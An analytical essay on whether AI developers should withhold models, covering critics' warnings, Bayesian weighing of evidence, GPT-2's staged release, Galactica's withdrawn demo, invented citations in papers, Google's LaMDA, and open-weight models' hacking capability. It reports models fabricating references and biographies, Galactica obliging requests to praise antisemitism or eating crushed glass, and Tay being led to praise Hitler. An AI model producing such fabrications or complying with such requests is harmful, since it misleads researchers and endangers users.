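Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji give the example of a Google search on how to handle a seizure. Google, which was using BERT to improve its search results, returned advice to hold the person down and put something in their mouth, neither of which a bystander should do. Birhane and Raji connected this to a study by the linguist Allyson Ettinger, who had asked a model to complete simple sentences. The model completed every positive sentence correctly but got every negative one wrong. For example, it finished both "a robin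 is" and "a robin is not" with a word such as "bird".

Birhane and Raji inferred the connection but didn't test whether the weakness had caused the search error. Still, Ettinger's result was specific enough to be useful before anyone got hurt. Google could have used it to decide to try medical questions whose correct answer begins with "do not". A general warning that language models are dangerous would not have helped Google choose what to try. The result applied to the models of its time, so a company launching a model in 2026 would need to run the test again.

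They also reported that small spelling mistakes could change a model's answers, which made the models unreliable for uses such as medical translation. A developer who writes fluent English may never notice this. In the invented case of the tenants' chatbot, the charity noticed because many of its clients make spelling mistakes when they ask for help. Clients who were given a wrong deadline also have more reason to remember the answer than users who were helped.

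However, personal experience is a poor guide to how often something goes wrong. Tenants go to the charity when they are already in trouble, so it will see a larger share of bad advice than the chatbot gives. The company can measure the error rate across thousands of conversations, but only if it knows to separate the polished messages from the misspelled ones, which the charity can tell it to do.

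Finding these faults takes work, and Birhane and Raji object that companies rarely pay for it. After ChatGPT produced racist and misogynist text, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked users to help improve it. Birhane and Raji say that the work often falls on scholars of colour, many of them Black women, and on junior researchers with little funding. This is unfair, and it means that a company hears only from people who can afford to work for it unpaid.

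Outsiders can't find faults in a model that nobody will let them use, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants critics to be able to stop a release. Birhane and Raji wanted a diverse range of people to try to break models. The obvious compromise is to pay a varied group of testers to use the model before the public can. Birhane and Raji conclude that a system which fails the people most likely to be harmed by it doesn't deserve "widespread release", which leaves room for this kind of testing.

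### How much a warning should change a company's mind

The content of a criticism matters more than its volume, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 model releases cause serious harm. Before hearing from any critics, a company should therefore give its own model a 10% chance of causing serious harm. Suppose also that 80% of harmful releases and 50% of harmless ones provoke a general outcry, and that critics publish a reproducible failure for 60% of harmful releases and only 5% of harmless ones.

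| What happens | Harmful releases (of 100) | Harmless releases (of 900) | Chance that the release is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| General outcry | 80 | 450 | 80 out of 530, about 15% |
| Reproducible failure report | 60 | 45 | 60 out of 105, about 57% |

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. For the failure report, the calculation is:

(0.60 × 0.10) ÷ (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.57

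The outcry is more common than the failure report among harmful releases, but it is weaker evidence because it is also common among harmless ones. The strength of each as evidence depends on the ratio of its rate among harmful releases to its rate among harmless ones, which is 1.6 for the outcry and 12 for the report.

The company can't treat the outcry and the report as separate evidence. People are often angry because they have read the report, so counting both would count some evidence twice. Ten thousand posts about the same wrong eviction deadline are evidence of only one error.

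A lack of outcry can also be informative. With these figures, only 20 of the 470 releases that provoke no outcry are harmful, or about 4%, so silence would reduce the company's estimate by more than half. But that assumes people have looked at the model. If it is still secret, or serves a group that journalists ignore, there would be no outcry even if it were harmful.

The weakest assumption is that critics find reproducible failures in only 5% of harmless releases. Anyone with enough patience can make almost any language model say something foolish. If critics could publish a failure for 30% of harmless models, a report would raise the estimate only to about 18%, little more than the outcry does. A failure report is strong evidence only when the failure would be surprising in a harmless model. A chatbot for tenants that repeatedly gets deadlines wrong for people with imperfect English meets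 that standard, but one that gives a single odd answer to a trick question doesn't.

Even a 57% chance of serious harm doesn't settle whether to release the model. If checking the report takes two days, the company should check it before deciding anything else. A 15% chance might also justify a delay if the harm would be severe and the company couldn't undo the release. The calculation helps the company judge how seriously to take a warning, but it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable or who should decide.

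### Who gets to decide

A company could have excellent evidence, assess it fairly and still lack the right to decide alone whether to release a model. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who hold power over others have to justify what they use it for, how they use it and why they should be the ones to hold it. A careful risk assessment mainly addresses the first. Even if the company gets every forecast right, the people affected can still ask why it should be the one to choose which risks they run.

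Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made a related argument in his 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He thought people would keep disagreeing about morality, so developers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could accept, rather than build their own moral theory into everyone's AI. Gabriel was writing about the values of AI systems, but release decisions raise the same problem. Somebody has to decide how many wrong deadlines are acceptable in return for faster advice, and testing the chatbot can't determine that number.

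*Democratising AI*, a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, separates four things people mean by the phrase: widening the use of AI, widening its development, sharing its profits and sharing decisions about it. A company that publishes a model's weights widens use and development, but people outside the company may have had no say in the decision to publish. Seger and colleagues gave shared decisions the main role because the other three aims can conflict and people need some way to settle the conflicts.

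The case for giving affected people a say is strongest when some people bear the risks and others get the benefits. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, to bear the environmental harm of English language models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, their language. The corrected carbon figure makes that example less striking, but the question applies to other harms. If the tenants' chatbot saved 200 households from eviction but caused 20 others, all of whom write in imperfect English, to lose their homes, the net gain would be 180 homes. The 20 households could accept that calculation and still object that nobody asked them.

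One objection is that companies routinely launch products without consulting everyone affected. Customers can refuse to buy them, and elected governments can regulate them. But refusing a product only protects people who have a choice. If the city council closes its advice desk because the chatbot is cheaper, a tenant who distrusts the chatbot has nowhere else to go. Governments are the obvious way to give everybody a say, and a company has less need to hold its own consultation where good laws exist. However, developers make most release decisions themselves, and governments rarely decide on individual models, although the United States did intervene over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

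### Objections that an estimate of harm can't settle

Using people's writing without their consent is the clearest example of a wrong that doesn't depend on how useful the model is. Ungless and colleagues point out that developers reuse texts that people wrote for a different purpose. The members of the tenants' forum were asking for help with their landlords, so it makes little sense to treat their posts as permission to build a commercial product.

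Defenders of the practice reply that people routinely learn from public writing without asking the author, and that no developer could get permission from everyone who has ever posted online. A strict consent rule might mean that only the few companies that already own enormous collections of text could build large models. These are serious points, but they don't show that developers are entitled to use anything public. Bender and colleagues note that gathering personal information into a model can do further harm even when the information was already online, because it gives people another way to find it.

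The objection's implications for a release decision are less obvious. If the company wronged the forum's members, it did so when it copied their posts, and cancelling the launch wouldn't undo that. But launching would let the company profit from the wrong, and if it published the weights, it could never remove the posts from other people's copies. The objection therefore gives the company a good reason to settle the matter before launch, by paying the members or retraining the model without their posts. Once the company has done so, the objection gives it much less reason to withhold the model permanently.

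The company can still use an estimate of harm to judge how many people it has affected and how much they might lose.

### Whether the critics speak for anyone else

The people who write critical papers and open letters are unelected, and their opinions may be unusual. For example, Bender told Tech Brew that language models were "fundamentally flawed" and that in many contexts nobody should ever deploy them, a view many daily chatbot users would dispute.

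Critics don't have to be representative of the people a model affects to offer evidence, because a reproducible error is real no matter who finds it. But how representative they are matters a great deal if they claim to speak for all of those people.

Surveys suggest that many people besides the critics are worried about AI. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 51% of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of the AI experts it surveyed. It also found that 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. Similar shares of both groups, 55% of the public and 57% of the experts, wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives.

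The same figures don't show that the public agrees with any particular critic. Someone may worry about losing their job and have no opinion about training data. Respondents also weren't asked whether a company should withhold a specific model, and people may answer more concrete questions differently. In 2025 OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and reported that they largely agreed with its existing rules. It changed some of the rules they disagreed with, but it had designed the exercise and chose which changes to make.

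Attitudes to AI also differ between countries. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. An American campaigner who wants a model withheld worldwide may be expressing a view that is common in the United States but much less common in other countries that would lose access.

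A representative survey wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because most people in it may have little at stake. If one person in 200 faces eviction in a given year, a random sample of 1,000 will include about five such people, and the other 995 could outvote them on whether the chatbot's mistakes are acceptable. A company that wants to know what the affected people think has to seek them out. It could ask a few hundred tenants from several cities, including some who have never contacted the charity, whether they share its complaint.

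### A right to be heard and a right to block

Someone can have a right to be heard about a release without having a right to stop it. Residents often have a right to object to a new building near their homes, and the planning authority has to consider the objection but can still approve the building. If each resident could block it, nobody could build anything that a single neighbour disliked.

A general veto would be even harder to apply to language models because withholding a model also affects people. Tenants who want to stop the chatbot might have to overrule other tenants who can't afford a lawyer and would rather risk using it. Both groups have a claim to be heard, and neither has an obvious right to decide for the other.

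People have a stronger claim to veto their own part in something than to veto the whole thing. A patient can refuse to join a medical trial but can't forbid everyone else to join. Similarly, a forum member could reasonably insist that the company leave her posts out, and a tenant could insist on speaking to a human adviser. The hard cases are those in which nobody can opt out alone. When a company publishes the weights of an image generator, for example, people can't keep themselves out of the fake pictures that others make with it. The case for letting affected people, or a public authority acting for them, block a release is much stronger when the harm is serious, individuals can't avoid it and the company can't reverse it.

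A right to be heard is worth little if people are consulted only after the decision. Ungless and colleagues complain that developers often invite marginalised communities to give feedback but not to take part in the design. Gebru made a similar complaint about the review of her paper, because her managers had told her to retract it before they would discuss the objections. A company that takes the right seriously would consult people while it can still change the model, and explain in writing why it accepted or rejected their requests.

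The company could also let the tenants help set the conditions for launch. Birhane and Raji say that a product isn't ready until it meets the expectations of those most likely to be harmed by it. This would amount to a veto if those people could change their expectations at any time, but the company could agree on a standard with the tenants in advance. For example, the chatbot might have to be as accurate about deadlines for people who write in broken English as for everyone else. The company would then test the chatbot against that standard.

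## Whether early warnings came true: GPT-2 and Galactica

GPT-2 (2019) and Galactica (2022) are useful tests of whether early warnings prove accurate, because people made specific predictions about both and enough time has passed to check them. OpenAI itself issued the warning about GPT-2, and many outside critics wanted the company to release more.

### OpenAI's forecast

GPT-2 could continue a one- or two-sentence prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI trained it in four sizes but published only the smallest when it announced the model in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published the rest over the next nine months.

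| Date (2019) | Version published | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A blog post and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the model's effects on society |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text and the final report |

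OpenAI decided to withhold the full GPT-2 model before the public had heard of it, so it was acting on its own forecast rather than on anyone's criticism. In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

Much of the criticism that followed was about OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that most academics who study language processing had reacted badly, saying that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published months earlier and that the company was keeping it secret to generate hype. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, thought the first complaint missed the point. He wrote that everyone he had spoken to outside the field was stunned, and that the hard part in technology is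 often showing that something is possible.

Howard was less sure about withholding the model, and said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release it. He estimated that another group could train a similar model for about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, while the small organisations that might build defences could not. But copying the model would take at least a couple of months, which would give everyone else time to prepare.

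The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but objected to how it had done so. OpenAI had published a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment to support it. It had also let a few journalists try the full model before independent researchers could, and one result was the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

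OpenAI had compared its decision to "responsible disclosure", in which a security researcher keeps a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. The EFF replied that nobody manufactures the public's willingness to believe fake news, so there was nobody to warn and no date by which the problem would be fixed. The EFF asked OpenAI to give academics the full model, and predicted that other large labs would start to think secrecy was acceptable.

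### What nine months of checking found

Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, sorted people who might misuse GPT-2 into three groups: people with little skill, programmers able to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as governments. They monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no sign that anyone had done it. Most of them didn't understand the technology, and their interest had faded by mid-May.

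The team thought media coverage of the launch had prompted this talk. That lends some support to the EFF's worry about alarming announcements, because a company that publicises a danger also shows would-be abusers where to look.

Watching forums reveals little about the third group, because governments and professional criminals don't discuss their plans in public. Solaiman and colleagues said so, and added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Their finding is therefore good evidence only that amateurs were not rushing to misuse the model.

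At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people would believe GPT-2's writing. They gave the model the opening of a real New York Times article, had it write the rest 20 times, and picked the three or four most readable results to show readers. Readers found the text from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article.

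A real propagandist producing thousands of articles wouldn't select them by hand, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study with a fully automatic process. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. The largest version improved only slightly on the 774-million-parameter one, and mainly in its best results. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that its output quickly came to reflect each ideology.

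OpenAI could detect GPT-2's text better than readers could. Its best detector identified the largest version's output with about 95% accuracy in tests where half the passages were human-written. The proportion would be very different on a real website. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts and the detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so only about 16% of the flagged posts would be GPT-2's. The detector also did worse on short passages, and a simpler detector's accuracy fell to 76% on text from a version of GPT-2 retrained on Amazon reviews.

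In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2, partly to show that outsiders could build one. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown model makes OpenAI's finding on misuse a little more informative. For the last three months of monitoring, anyone could download a comparable model without OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI still saw no significant move towards misuse.

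### The harms that came later

The harms OpenAI feared occurred about four years later, through other models. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, counted 49 sites filled with AI-generated articles in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write posts and articles. It judged that none had gained much of an audience by using them. By the same year, automated phishing was as effective as phishing by human experts.

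OpenAI correctly predicted how people would misuse language models, but not which model they would use. Solaiman and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that an easy public interface for producing text in bulk would help unskilled abusers, and that someone would eventually build one, as OpenAI itself later did, though they couldn't say when.

The EFF's prediction has also held up fairly well. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, and by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had finished models they had not released. But it is hard to attribute this to the GPT-2 decision. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for keeping GPT-4's details secret, and a company with a valuable product would probably have kept secrets anyway. Other developers have continued to publish their models' weights.

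### Galactica's three days

Meta launched its public demo of Galactica on 15 November 2022. The team behind it ran Papers with Code, a website Meta had bought in 2019 that matches research papers with the software they used. They had trained the model on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts. Meta said that it could summarise papers, solve maths problems, write encyclopedia articles and annotate molecules. Yann LeCun went further, promising that it would produce whole papers with references.

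The model did have real strengths. According to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*, the researchers reported that it solved 20.4% of the problems in a standard maths test, compared with 8.8% for Google's much larger PaLM. But a maths test doesn't measure whether a model tells the truth about the scientific literature, and people who tried the demo soon found that it often didn't:

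- The references that Michael Black found it inventing sometimes carried the names of real researchers, Vice reported.
- Gary Marcus asked for an encyclopedia article about himself and judged 85% of it false, including his birthday and education.
- Other users got a confident article on the history of bears in space.
- Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, found that the demo returned nothing at all for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of its filters.
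- Some people asked it to describe the benefits of antisemitism or of eating crushed glass, and it obliged.

Agnew's example is the reverse of the others. The team had added filters to avoid criticism over offensive text, but was then criticized because the filters also blocked legitimate research.

LeCun later complained that asking Galactica about crushed glass was like stabbing someone and then calling for a ban on kitchen knives. That defence is reasonable for a prompt nobody would type in earnest, but it doesn't apply to the fabricated references, because Meta had invited people to ask for references.

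The critics also predicted how such a model would affect science. Black, who was the most specific, expected its text to "slip into real scientific submissions", where it would be wrong and hard to detect. He thought researchers would be cited for papers they had never written, and other authors would copy the false citations into their own work. According to The Decoder, Marcus predicted a "tipping point in a gigantic increase in the flow of misinformation" if nobody stopped the model.

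Emily Bender said that a language model has no access to truth, a point much like one she had made in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Earlier in 2022 she and Chirag Shah had warned that search engines built on such models could spread false information and increase polarisation.

The Galactica demo went offline early on Thursday 17 November. Meta thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused" the demo, but it left the model available to researchers.

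### Who ended the demo

People at Meta have given different accounts of why this happened. LeCun gave his first within weeks, in the comments under *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman. He wrote that the team was so distraught by the reaction that it chose to take the demo down, and that neither Meta's public relations staff nor its research managers made the decision. He objected particularly to critics who had accused his colleagues of acting unethically. Gelman replied that if the choice was the team's, it didn't seem fair to blame the critics for it.

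Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company had removed the Galactica demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said that Meta had misjudged people's expectations and should have published a guide to responsible use. She described the launch as low-key and said that people had mistaken a research project for a product that would write their papers.

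Ross Taylor, who led the project, has made that last point harder to accept. He told Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor many scientists use, to offer Galactica as a "co-pilot for writing papers". The team therefore planned to help people write papers, even if it didn't intend the model to write them alone.

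Taylor also said the references were so bad because the team had raised the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into its choice of each word. They had done this to make the demo's prose read better, and he said the references had worked well otherwise. If he is right, a private tester could have found the fault and the team could have reduced it before launch by lowering this one setting, although this would not have stopped the articles about bears.

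He said the launch was a deliberate risk, taken because his small team wanted to be first and a public demo would quickly show them what scientists would ask. He called the criticism "obviously overblown" and said it "reached a critical point where things didn't work out". He also hinted at reasons for the takedown that he might not be free to discuss, and said people would be shocked to hear them.

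According to LeCun, the hostility itself drove the team to withdraw the demo. By Pineau's account, Meta would have had the same reason to withdraw it after a private complaint, because the demo would have misled users whether or not anyone was angry. Taylor says his own account is incomplete. Nobody outside Meta can tell which account is closest to the truth, so Galactica is weak evidence that critics can force a lab to end a release.

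By 2024 LeCun was blaming Black for getting Galactica taken down, in the exchange that Naik reported. Black asked whether LeCun really thought the public could tell a demo from a product when it came from Meta with a slick website and heavy promotion. Black thought Meta was right to take the demo down, and he approved of leaving the model available to researchers because this made clear that it was a prototype. He did not oppose language models in general, and said he used them in his own research.

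Other researchers have since gathered evidence on LeCun's further claim in that exchange, that language models had done scientific publishing no harm.

### Machine-written text in scientific papers

Many surveys of AI in science count only researchers who use chatbots to improve their English, but people sometimes cite these surveys as evidence that researchers let chatbots supply references that don't exist. Such references mislead readers, whether or not the researcher means to, while a researcher who gets help with her English is still reporting her own results.

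*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) searched more than 15 million abstracts for words, such as "delves", that became far more common after chatbots arrived than earlier trends would predict. From the size of the excess, it estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang et al., 2025) used a different statistical method and estimated that the share in computer science was as high as 22% by September 2024.

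These figures describe the papers' style and don't show that the science is wrong. The help with writing may considerably benefit authors whose first language isn't English, so LeCun's optimism on this point was reasonable.

However, studies have found invented references in published conference papers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai and colleagues (2026) checked the papers from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 that cited at least one work that doesn't exist. Most were from 2025, and about half came from the most recent conference. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported 100 invented citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a major AI conference. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding invented citations, but anyone can easily check whether a cited paper exists.

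All of these papers had passed peer review, as Black had feared. He was wrong that invented references would be hard to detect, since reviewers hadn't looked them up. The problem is also still small, affecting about 1% of the NeurIPS papers, and the organisers pointed out that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the research. Neither count measures how often later authors have copied the false references, which was the part of Black's prediction that would do lasting damage.

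The volume of papers has become a problem too. França and Monserrat predicted that language models would greatly increase the number of papers, because universities reward researchers for publishing a lot and the models make publishing faster. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, later found that researchers who appeared to have adopted the models posted about a third more papers on arXiv, a site where scientists share papers before peer review. On two similar sites the increase was over 50%. They also found that polished writing was no longer a reliable sign of good work in papers that seemed to have been written with a model's help.

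In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review, because its volunteers could not cope with the number submitted. People who used to share such papers there before review no longer can, even if their own work is honest. LeCun's 2024 claim that publishing had not been hurt is harder to defend now than it was then.

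Language models did not cause all of the damage. Paper mills, businesses that sell fake research to scientists who need publications, were growing quickly before ChatGPT existed. Language models lower their costs, but the demand comes from the way universities hire and promote people.

### How the warnings compare

| Warning | Was the failure real? | Did the predicted harm follow? | When? | Through which model? |
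|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: people will use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and abuse | Yes, readers often believed its text | Not visibly with GPT-2; later yes, though the influence operations OpenAI caught gained little audience | Mostly from 2023 | Later and more capable models |
| Black: invented references will enter real papers | Yes, anyone could reproduce it | Yes, in a small share of papers | Clearly by 2025 | General chatbots |
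| Marcus: a tipping point for misinformation | Yes, the model wrote fluent falsehoods | Partly; AI-written sites multiplied, but nobody has shown a tipping point | From 2023 | General chatbots |
| Bender and Shah: search built on language models will spread falsehoods and polarise people | Yes | The first part yes, the second unproven | By 2025 | Chatbots that search the web |

The evidence for the last row includes *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists checked more than 3,000 answers that four widely used chatbots gave to questions about the news, and found a significant problem in 45% of the answers.

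In every row, the people who gave the warning correctly identified what was wrong with the technology. They were much worse at predicting the size and timing of the harm, and none of the harms depended on the particular model they were warning about. The Decoder suggested this last point in November 2022, when it wrote that scientists deprived of Galactica might use ordinary language models that were even less accurate. Scientists did use such models after ChatGPT appeared, two weeks after Galactica.

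Black's warning was the easiest to check, since Meta could have looked up ten of Galactica's references and found that some did not exist. OpenAI could test only part of its forecast about GPT-2 in advance, because it could measure whether people believed the text but had to wait to see whether anyone would abuse it.

Two cases can't show how often warnings come true. People still discuss GPT-2 and Galactica because both became famous, and they have mostly forgotten the warnings about models that caused no trouble. The two cases also don't show what would have happened if GPT-2 had been fully released at once or Galactica's demo had stayed online. GPT-2's slow release may have prevented some misuse, or there may have been none to prevent, and Galactica's demo was not online long enough to affect the scientific literature. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to record warnings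 as people make them, including the obscure ones, and check them all several years later.

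## What withholding a model achieves when others release theirs

Most of the harms predicted for GPT-2 and Galactica came about through other models, which suggests an argument against withholding any model. If a competitor will soon release something similar, holding a model back prevents nothing, and the public goes without a useful tool in the meantime. Google's experience is a good test of this argument, because the company kept a capable chatbot from the public for more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

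### Google's unreleased chatbot

Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started a chatbot as a side project. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer design behind most modern language models, later joined him. Google described the chatbot as Meena in a 2020 paper and then renamed it LaMDA. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, the two men asked Google to give outside researchers access, tried to get the chatbot into the Google Assistant and later proposed a public demo. Executives refused each time, at least once on the grounds that it didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness.

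In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented LaMDA at the company's annual conference by playing two recorded conversations. The model answered questions as Pluto in one and as a paper aeroplane in the other. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google late that year, and in 2022 their startup released chatbots that play characters such as Socrates.

Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer it fired that year after he published conversations with the chatbot and claimed it was sentient. He said the company dropped the plan when his claims began to cause controversy internally. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that Google let people try LaMDA that August, but only in a few structured scenarios.

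ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. At a Google staff meeting two weeks later, employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, said that chatbots often give convincing answers that are wrong, and that a company of Google's size faced more "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. CNBC, which first reported the meeting, quoted Dean as saying that Google was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup".

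In TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, Lemoine predicted that if ChatGPT became a real threat, Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA". He was nearly right. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA.

Google also changed how it approved products. An internal presentation, which The New York Times reviewed, described a "Green Lane" that would push the employees who check technology for fairness to approve it faster. Development teams would do some of their own reviews. Google would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said obviously meant increasing it.

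### Whether critics caused the caution

The clearest link between ethics-based criticism and Google's caution goes back to 2018. Employees protested against a contract to help the US Department of Defense identify targets in drone footage, and Google gave up the work. Pichai then announced AI principles that included testing for safety and limiting unfair bias. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the chatbot Meena, said executives later cited these principles when they refused to release it. The protest over military work may therefore have helped keep Meena off the market.

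Fox Business also attributes Google's caution to years of controversy, including internal arguments about bias and accuracy. But the current and former employees it interviewed said these episodes had made executives fear for the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Some employees were also thinking of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler. A company would want to avoid a similar incident even if it gave no thought to AI ethics.

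Google was hardly deferring to its ethicists, though it could still have worried that they were right. It had ousted prominent researchers who were studying the technology's risks, including Timnit Gebru after the dispute over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (Fortune, 2023).

Google's quick reversal doesn't prove that it had only feared embarrassment. Chatbots still made things up in February 2023, as they had in December, but a company that cared only about the public might also have reversed its decision. Once millions of people were using ChatGPT, releasing a second chatbot with the same faults added less harm than releasing the first would have.

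Dean's comparison with a startup is more revealing, because a wrong answer misleads a user just as badly whichever company gives it. Google could argue that people trust it more and so would check its answers less, but Pichai and Dean were talking about the company's reputation. The record therefore fits a fear of embarrassment better than a judgement about harm, and critics were one of several reasons to expect it.

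Google had some reason for caution. Google's and Microsoft's first previews of their chatbots contained errors, and Microsoft had to shorten conversations with its Bing chatbot after users reported disturbing replies. Mollman (2023) reports that Google workers questioned Pichai after a "demoralizing" demo of Bard. Google says it made LaMDA safer and more accurate during the years it held the chatbot back. But in December 2022 neither Pichai nor Dean claimed that the delay was meant to help anyone outside the company prepare for chatbots.

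### When a rival's release makes withholding futile

To decide whether withholding is worthwhile, a company can compare the harm it would prevent with the benefit it would give up. It should withhold the model when

pH(1 − r) > B(1 − s)

Here p is the chance that the release causes serious harm, H is the size of that harm, and B is the benefit of the release. Other models would cause a share r of the harm and bring a share s of the benefit anyway. The left side is the marginal risk of the release, and the right side is its marginal benefit.

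Suppose that p is 0.15, H is 100 and B is 10, with harm and benefit measured in the same units.

| What other models would do anyway | r | s | Harm prevented by withholding | Benefit lost by withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 15 | 10 | Withhold |
| Replace harm and benefit equally | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 4 | Withhold |
| Replace more of the harm | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6 | 8 | Release |
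| Replace more of the benefit | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12 | 4 | Withhold |

If rivals replace 60% of both the harm and the benefit, the release's effects on each shrink by the same proportion, and withholding is still better. If rivals replace all of both, releasing the model makes no more difference than withholding it. The futility argument therefore succeeds only if other models would replace more of the harm than of the benefit. In this example, if rivals replace 60% of the harm, release is better only when they replace less than 40% of the benefit.

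Withholding a model can prevent little harm when others release theirs. For example, a chatbot for tenants might give wrong eviction deadlines about as often as the general chatbots tenants already use, but be the only one that can fill in the local court's forms. Withholding it would prevent few wrong deadlines and deprive tenants of help with the forms. Withholding a model would probably also prevent little fraud, because a fraudster needs only one model that writes a convincing email and could use one that others have released.

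What withholding a model achieves depends partly on how a rival releases its own. If the rival hosts its model behind good filters, ordinary customers get most of the benefit there, while criminals get little help. Customers then lose less from the withholding, which can still prevent misuse. Withholding prevents much less harm if the rival releases open weights, since anyone can remove the safeguards.

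The value of r also depends on timing. If harm would be spread evenly over two years and an equivalent rival model appears after six months, the rival model would cause 18 of the 24 months' harm, so r is 0.75. Withholding still prevents the first six months of harm, and it prevents more if people use that time to protect themselves, because the rival model will then do less damage.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to overestimate r. The rule also doesn't cover objections about consent, which apply regardless of what rivals do.

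### How far open models trail closed ones

Several groups have measured how soon open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model available with earlier leading models and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. A previous analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

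Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and Epoch can include only models with enough public results.

General capability is a rough guide to harm, so a company worried about hacking needs more specific figures. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides some. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which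 was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

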